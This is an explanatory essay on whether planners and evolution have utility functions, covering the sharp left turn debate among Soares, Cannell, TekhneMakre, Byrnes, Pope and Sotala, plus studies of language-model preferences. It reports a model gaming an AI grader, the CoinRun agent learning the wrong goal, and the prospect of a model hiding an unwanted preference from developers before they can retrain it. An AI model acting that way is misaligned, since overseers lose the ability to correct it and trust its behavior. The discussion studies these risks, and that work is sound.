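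Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* calls these two parts direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization works out a good answer for the situation at hand, while amortized optimization relies on a function learned from many earlier situations. The writer who recommends the post treats them as two ends of a spectrum. That description fits Leela's network, which looks two turns ahead without a search program, but only by using mechanisms it learned in training.

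Selected behavior can also work in new conditions that resemble the old ones, as it did in the simulated gene networks. A planner with an accurate model can handle new conditions without that resemblance. Opus 5 did poorly on the unfamiliar combination of rules, which suggests that today's language models fall somewhere between selected behavior and planners with accurate models.

### Whether planners have utility functions

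AlphaZero scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and favors moves with a high expected score. Given a choice between a certain draw and a line that wins 45 percent of the time and loses 55 percent, it should take the draw, because the gamble has an expected score of −0.10. If a programmer changed the score for a draw to −0.5, the same search should prefer the gamble. An ideal version of the program would have a utility function in the strict sense, one that programmers write before the game and can change. The real program only approximates one, since its choice can depend on how many positions it has time to examine.

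Other systems reach goals without maximizing anything. In comments on a related discussion, Douglas describes decision transformers, which learn to predict what players do in recorded games. To make one play, the user specifies that the player eventually wins, and it outputs the move such a player would probably have made. It plays reasonably well without a utility function, but its characteristic mistake is to favor a worse move because more players chose it. Suppose 900 recorded players chose a move that wins 30 percent of the time and 100 chose one that wins 60 percent of the time. The winners then include 270 players who made the first move and 60 who made the second, so a decision transformer would choose the worse move about 82 percent of the time.

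Language models also start out by learning to predict what people write, so it isn't obvious that their choices should be consistent. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of about 500. They fitted each model's answers with a formula that gives every outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*²:

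probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ[(*μx* − *μy*) ÷ √(*σx*² + *σy*²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.2 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 79 percent of the time.

More capable models fitted the formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. The larger models also tended to value a lottery at close to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. This is a stronger test than the absence of cycles, because a consistent ranking of outcomes does not determine how a model values lotteries.

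Mazeika and colleagues used models' preferences to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in some countries far above lives in others, with Americans near the bottom. If these numbers reflected a real utility function, an agent that used it to plan could do great harm.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that they did. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about values shift with small changes in presentation, and that forcing a choice between two options can create an apparent preference that mostly disappears when the model may call the options equal. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make in specific scenarios, and found that a minor change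 in a prompt's wording often reversed a choice.

Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for one such effect by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent between the two. This is reasonable if the model has no preference, but it can also make answers that depend on the format look like settled preferences. The fitted utilities describe a regularity in how models answer one kind of question. To show that the utilities guide an agent, researchers would have to use them to predict its behavior in a long task where nobody asks it to choose between outcomes.

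A model can plan well in each task without having the same preferences in all of them. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what its user wanted. Such a model could plan well enough to give up a queen for checkmate in one task and to win a grader's approval in the next, but a single utility function may not explain its choices in both.

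## Human beings as planners made by selection

Natural selection, like gradient descent, does not look ahead, but it has produced planners. Humans can imagine a plan and reject it without trying it. Writers on AI alignment often cite humans as a precedent, because a process without foresight selected for one thing and produced planners that want something else. Some versions of this argument work only if evolution has a utility function that humans do not share. Others require only a selection history, meaning a record of which heritable variants spread and why.

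### Taste buds and screwdrivers

Fifty thousand years ago, food rich in sugar and fat was scarce, and people who liked it were more likely to survive and have children, so the genes behind this liking spread. People still like such food where it is now cheap, even when it harms them. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

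Yudkowsky uses this example in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In the longer quotation in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection can only change how common a trait is, according to how its earlier bearers fared, so it cannot fit an individual's behavior to a particular situation.

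Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. A designer imagined a screw and made a tool to turn it, but the tool contains no record of that purpose and will not reshape itself to fit a different screw. A taste bud's origin, function and consequences can be separated in the same way. It exists because many ancestors liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. It makes a person want more of a food. In a rich country, the person may then gain weight and have fewer children. Of these three facts, only the taste bud's function describes something inside the organism.

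Taste buds change what a person wants, and the person works out how to get it. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes this as a late development. Selection produced fixed behaviors, such as growing toward light, for a long time before it produced drives, such as hunger, that animals find their own ways to satisfy. A hungry person can take cheese from a refrigerator even though no gene specifies that behavior. A planner can therefore change its methods within minutes when its surroundings change, while selection needs many generations to change the drives.

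The thesis that human beings are planners made by selection requires only a history of selection. We can infer from the human liking for sugar that sugar once helped people reproduce, but not that anything was aiming at reproduction.

### Contraception and the sharp left turn

For most of history, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they wanted them. Contraception lets people have sex without having children. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares treats this as a warning. Apes could not have reasoned about inclusive fitness, so selection could give them only drives that usually promoted it. Humans can reason about it, but most who understand it do not adopt it as their goal.

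Soares expects something similar in AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn". At some point, he predicts, a system will start to work very well in domains far beyond its training, including ones that let it reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have, but its alignment will not carry over to those domains. An AI that behaved well during training might have done so because of drives that matched its developers' wishes only in that setting.

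In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that people regularly give up some inclusive fitness for other things they value. The stronger is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value inclusive fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Human behavior directly supports the weaker claim, but the stronger one also depends on how much an AI would give up for its other goals and how much power it would have.

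Birth rates show how widely people make this trade. Where few children die, a population without migration replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.25, down from about five in the 1960s, and that more than half of all countries were below 2.1. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. At that rate, without migration, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

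One reader in the debate replied that low-fertility groups will shrink and others will replace them, so selection will correct the decline. The beetle arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long this could take. Suppose one person in a hundred is inclined to raise three children instead of two, and all their children inherit the inclination. The ratio of this type to the rest grows by half each generation, so the type reaches half the population after about eleven generations, or roughly 300 years. Real inclinations pass less reliably from parent to child, which would slow the change.

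Another reader answered that culture and technology may change too fast for selection to keep up, and that people with the most freedom to choose their family size tend to have small families. The two readers were partly discussing different things, since the first described what selection does to a population and the second described what people do when they can choose. Even if selection brought large families back, that would not show that today's parents had wanted to spread their genes.

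### Eight billion people as a success

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the human case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He takes evolution's utility function to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and argues that if a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Humans achieved this by planning, with brains that pursued rough substitutes for fitness. Cannell reasons that any mismatch between those substitutes and fitness must have done little harm, because human genes became so numerous.

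Cannell takes failure to mean extinction, which could happen if a species became too intelligent to bother reproducing. He notes that archaeologists have found no ruined cities of intelligent dinosaurs. But intelligence may be so rare that humans are the only case. Even if half of all intelligent species died out this way, any observer would belong to a species that had not yet done so. Cannell acknowledges this bias, which is hard to correct for with only one known case.

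Besides a selection history, this argument needs a score by which evolution succeeds or fails, and critics dispute the score he chose. A commenter, TekhneMakre, objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total number of copies. Suppose 1,000 members of a population of one million each carry one copy of a gene, and its spread reduces the population to ten, each with one copy. The number of copies has fallen by 99 percent, while the gene's share has risen from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

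Another commenter considered an outcome like this an obvious evolutionary failure, and so a reason to reject relative frequency as the measure. Others replied that selection does promote such genes, however bad the outcome. The cheating bacteria and the models of evolutionary suicide support that claim.

Cannell argued that the choice of measure doesn't matter because humans do well on any reasonable one, but relative frequency gives humanity as a whole no score. The shares of a gene's variants always add up to 100 percent, whether the species has eight billion members or eight thousand. One reader proposed total body mass instead. Cattle do better than humans by that measure because people breed them for food.

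Cannell replied that selection also acts among groups and species, where larger numbers can count as success. TekhneMakre accepted that such selection exists but held that competition among genes within the human lineage accounted for nearly all of the design of human brains. TekhneMakre said Cannell had picked an extreme outcome of a search and then declared that outcome to have been the goal all along. Any utility function fitted afterwards has this problem. The size of the human population shows that human drives have been compatible with enormous growth, and Cannell can make that point without giving evolution a utility function, but calling humans "aligned" requires one.

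### What people are trying to do

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a 2023 dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, and turned to individuals. TekhneMakre pointed out that few men are eager to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have more descendants. A man with two children passes on each of his gene copies once on average, while a donor with 100 children passes each on 50 times. Many couples who could raise children deliberately avoid pregnancy. TekhneMakre would also find a world populated only by copies of TekhneMakre repellent, though a fitness maximizer should welcome it.

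Cannell answered that individual failures are normal. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection depends on some doing worse than others. He argued that it makes no evolutionary difference whether an animal died young or chose not to breed.

Animals that leave no offspring can differ in what they were trying to do. A male elephant seal that loses every fight may have spent all his strength on getting mates. A childless man who never considers donating sperm has not tried to have a hundred children. Only the man's case is evidence that a planner has goals other than reproduction.

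Cannell mentioned some exceptions: men who make great efforts to donate sperm for little or no money, men who committed serious crimes to father more children, and noble families concerned with their bloodlines. TekhneMakre agreed that the most determined donors probably count as maximizers, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thought such people were very rare.

In comments on Cannell's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the same evidence to separate two claims. A system trained for a goal does not necessarily come to want that goal explicitly, just as most people do not explicitly want to maximize their inclusive fitness. But such a system can come to want it, because there is almost certainly someone who understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximize it. Both conclusions can rest on how selection shaped human drives and on what people now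 want, without assuming that evolution has a utility function.

Cannell thought critics also misunderstood what a well-designed brain would look like. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so an animal that calculated how each bite would affect its number of descendants would do worse than one that simply liked fat. Selection should therefore produce brains full of useful substitutes for fitness. This explains well why humans have the drives they do, but it doesn't show that those drives will keep serving fitness when people find new ways to satisfy them.

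TekhneMakre also denied that population growth reveals what people want. People develop technology for many reasons, and the power it gives them over their surroundings helps more of them survive. A better test is what they do once they have that power. By this test, the fall in birth rates since the 1960s counts against Cannell, although the desire for children has not disappeared.

The two also disagreed about using the future as evidence. TekhneMakre and others hope for a time when people no longer depend on DNA, perhaps because they have moved their minds onto computers. Cannell called it circular to count an event that hasn't happened as a failure of alignment. TekhneMakre replied that people's present intentions are evidence of what they want. That seems right about their goals, but people may want to leave DNA behind and never manage it.

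During the dialogue, TekhneMakre stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution. The critic now held that a utility function, in the sense that matters for AI, ranks long-run futures and guides a strategic general optimizer. On this view, humans may have something like one, since they can want a flourishing civilization thousands of years from now. Evolution does not have one, and neither does a program that searches for fast computer chip layouts, since the program considers nothing beyond the chip.

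The critic then proposed two terms. An agent is "values-misaligned" with its maker if the maker is also an agent and the new agent's pursuits override the maker's goals. It is "selection-misaligned" if a powerful process selected for one thing and produced a strategic optimizer that aims for another. TekhneMakre thinks that humans are selection-misaligned with the process that produced their lineage, but that values-misalignment with evolution makes little sense because evolution is not an agent.

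Cannell answered that any optimizing process has a direction, and that its direction is its utility function. As evidence that evolution has a utility function, he argued that a record of all the DNA that ever existed could be greatly compressed, which would be impossible for random sequences. But copying alone makes DNA compressible, since relatives share long stretches of it even where selection has no effect. A process can also have a direction at each moment without there being a function that rises throughout, as the lizards' cycle shows. Cannell's argument supports calling evolution an optimizer in a loose sense, which TekhneMakre had already accepted.

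### Objectives that fit the same history

Even someone who grants that evolution had an objective has to decide which one. Byrnes pointed out that the history of life looks exactly as it would if a learning algorithm had been rewarding genes for copies in physical DNA. It looks just the same if the algorithm had also counted DNA in accurate simulations, or copies in any format that works like DNA. One could add further objectives to this list without end. They disagree only about situations that have not yet occurred:

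| Supposed objective | People today | People whose cells use another molecule instead of DNA | People simulated on computers, with their DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in physical DNA | High | Zero | Zero |
| Copies in DNA, physical or accurately simulated | High | Zero | High |
| Copies in any format that works like DNA | High | High | High |

If everyone moved into a simulation, humans would have failed completely by the first standard and succeeded by the other two. Unlike a genetic algorithm, nature has no code that specifies which copies count. Selection has acted only on variants that existed, and none of them differed in whether simulated copies counted.

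Life has probably changed its genetic format before, because early organisms seem to have stored their genes in RNA. Selection would have produced the switch to DNA under any of these descriptions of its objective, so the switch doesn't settle which one is right. The broadest objective sounds the most natural because the general theory of natural selection applies to anything that copies itself with heritable differences, and few people would call the switch a failure of RNA's evolution.

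Underdetermination is a problem for both Cannell's claim of success and predictions that humans will one day betray evolution's goal, because both depend on a particular utility function. It does not affect the smaller claim about drives. However one defines a copy, people evolved a liking for sweet food because that liking helped their ancestors leave descendants, and they now eat sweet food for the taste.

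Training can be ambiguous in the same way even when programmers write the objective down. Byrnes mentions CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards could not determine which one the agent learned. The example illustrates Soares's point without relying on evolution, though Byrnes notes that some people dismiss it because they think the agent was too simple to understand its reward.

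Byrnes also asked, separately from what an AI would want, how likely a trained system is to fail catastrophically at its training goal if nobody takes special care over alignment. He thought Soares might put the probability at 90 percent or more. Byrnes gave no general figure himself, because the answer depends on the learning algorithm, but he guessed about 50 percent for the kind he expects developers to use. He doesn't think human evolution resembles that kind of algorithm closely enough to help with the estimate.

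A related question is whether an AI only needs to want something close to its training goal. An ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted something very close to inclusive fitness. Byrnes warned that an agent that gains the power to reshape itself and the world can reach situations in which two closely matched goals diverge. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it hard.

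### Drives that people still have

Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures the strength of selection and isn't its target. He also thinks contraception is a poor example of drives going astray. The desire for sex was never enough on its own, because human babies need years of care. People also had to want children and want to protect them. Most people still do, and in a 2022 survey he cites, only 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

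People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Foragers have to carry small children from place to place, and their children produce little food until their teens. Farmers can put children to work much earlier and tend to have more of them. Some foragers practiced infanticide when they could not support another child. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, whom Bugos and McCarthy studied in the 1980s, 54 of 141 births ended that way. Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires and a flexible way of weighing them, and that this weighing still works much as it always did.

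A respondent agreed that the drives are old but said that the argument about AI depends only on old drives having new consequences. Fear of death, curiosity and concern for others existed long before anyone could eradicate a disease. When people learned enough, the same drives led them to manufacture vaccines and organize a worldwide campaign against smallpox. Abstract drives don't specify a method, so a planner's behavior can change suddenly even if its motives stay the same.

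Sotala replied that ancient people would still have understood why anyone wanted to destroy a disease. If an AI extended its drives to new situations in such a recognizable way, people might be content with the result. He accepted a weak form of the argument from evolution, that good behavior in one setting does not guarantee the same behavior in another. He objected to a stronger form, in which evolution optimized humans for one goal and their behavior then became almost unrecognizable by that standard. Only the stronger form assumes that evolution pursued something like a single objective.

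Sotala's account requires only that humans have a history of selection, because it compares people with the traits that selection favored in their ancestors. He argues that humans have many competing drives because selection favored many different traits. He is hopeful about AI because developers could train it consistently toward one thing. CoinRun is a reason for caution, since its reward never changed during training and the agent still learned to run to the right instead of toward the coin.

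### How far AI training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the human case has no bearing on the sharp left turn, because the human case resulted from a feature of evolution that AI training lacks. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of it. If only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still accumulate more than 100,000 updates in a generation.

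On this account, human abilities took off because people found a way to preserve learning that had previously been lost when each individual died. (Pope's contrast is a little too sharp, since some other animals also pass on skills. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to crack nuts by watching adults.) AI developers normally put most of their computing power into training one large model, which keeps what it learns, rather than training billions of learners from scratch, discarding what each has learned and slightly adjusting the design. So there is no similar body of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly begin to keep.

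Pope's second point about contraception is that people alive today learned from today's world, not from life on the savanna. Pope compares ancient and modern people to two separate training runs of the same learning system, which produced different habits because the experience was different. The usual story instead treats humans as a single system that selection trained in one environment and that behaves differently in another.

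How much this weakens Soares's argument depends on whether one compares an AI model with the human genome or with an adult's brain. The usual story holds up if the comparison is with the genome, since selection produced the genome, including the drives that guide learning, and it now develops in surroundings unlike those that shaped it. But an AI model's weights contain the results of its own learning, as an adult's brain does and a genome does not, so Pope's comparison is closer for predicting what a trained model will do in a new setting. His argument does not depend on whether evolution has a utility function, because he questions whether the same mechanism operates in both processes.

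Pope thought AI could still progress rapidly if AI systems helped with AI research or sought out training data that gave them new abilities. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave more room for experiments. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Mowshowitz objected that Pope credits the same mechanisms for the human leap. People also improved their own methods and gathered new knowledge to learn from.

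Mowshowitz's objection shows that the human case can still illustrate a feedback loop that AI might share, but not that the loop would be as sudden in AI as it was in humans, because that depends on how much unused capacity there is to release. Another reader later asked whether models that reason at length before answering had made evolution a better comparison again. Such a model does a lot of work within a single task, and if it kept the results and built on them later, it would come closer to what people do through culture.

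Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), gives most weight to what he calls autonomous learning. Humans developed mathematics, science and industry without a teacher who already knew the answers, by noticing which ideas made sense together and building on them. An AI that could do the same would move far beyond the examples its developers had used to shape its behavior. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work. His reasons concern how such an AI would learn, so he can hold this view while rejecting human evolution as a close model of AI training.

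A commenter on the review was more hopeful, arguing that if abilities grow fairly smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and fix gaps in its training before they build the next. The commenter made an exception for AI that improves itself, especially with no human involved. Byrnes replied that this amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet, though he admitted that his paraphrase was uncharitable.

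Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, which is some evidence against smooth growth. But Soares predicted both a jump in ability and a failure of alignment to keep up, and game scores don't measure alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to human evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that developers do not get the goals they train for. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, and then used their intelligence to produce the taste without the energy. An observer who knew only that selection favored eating energy-rich food would have been unlikely to predict this.

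Most objections to "evolution's utility function" do not apply to the sweetness example, which needs only an account of why the taste for sweetness spread. Pope's objection still applies. Developers can test a model, find an unwanted preference and retrain the model, whereas selection could not adjust anyone's tastes in response to the first packet of sucralose. How much testing and retraining help depends on whether developers find the preference before the model can hide it or act on it.
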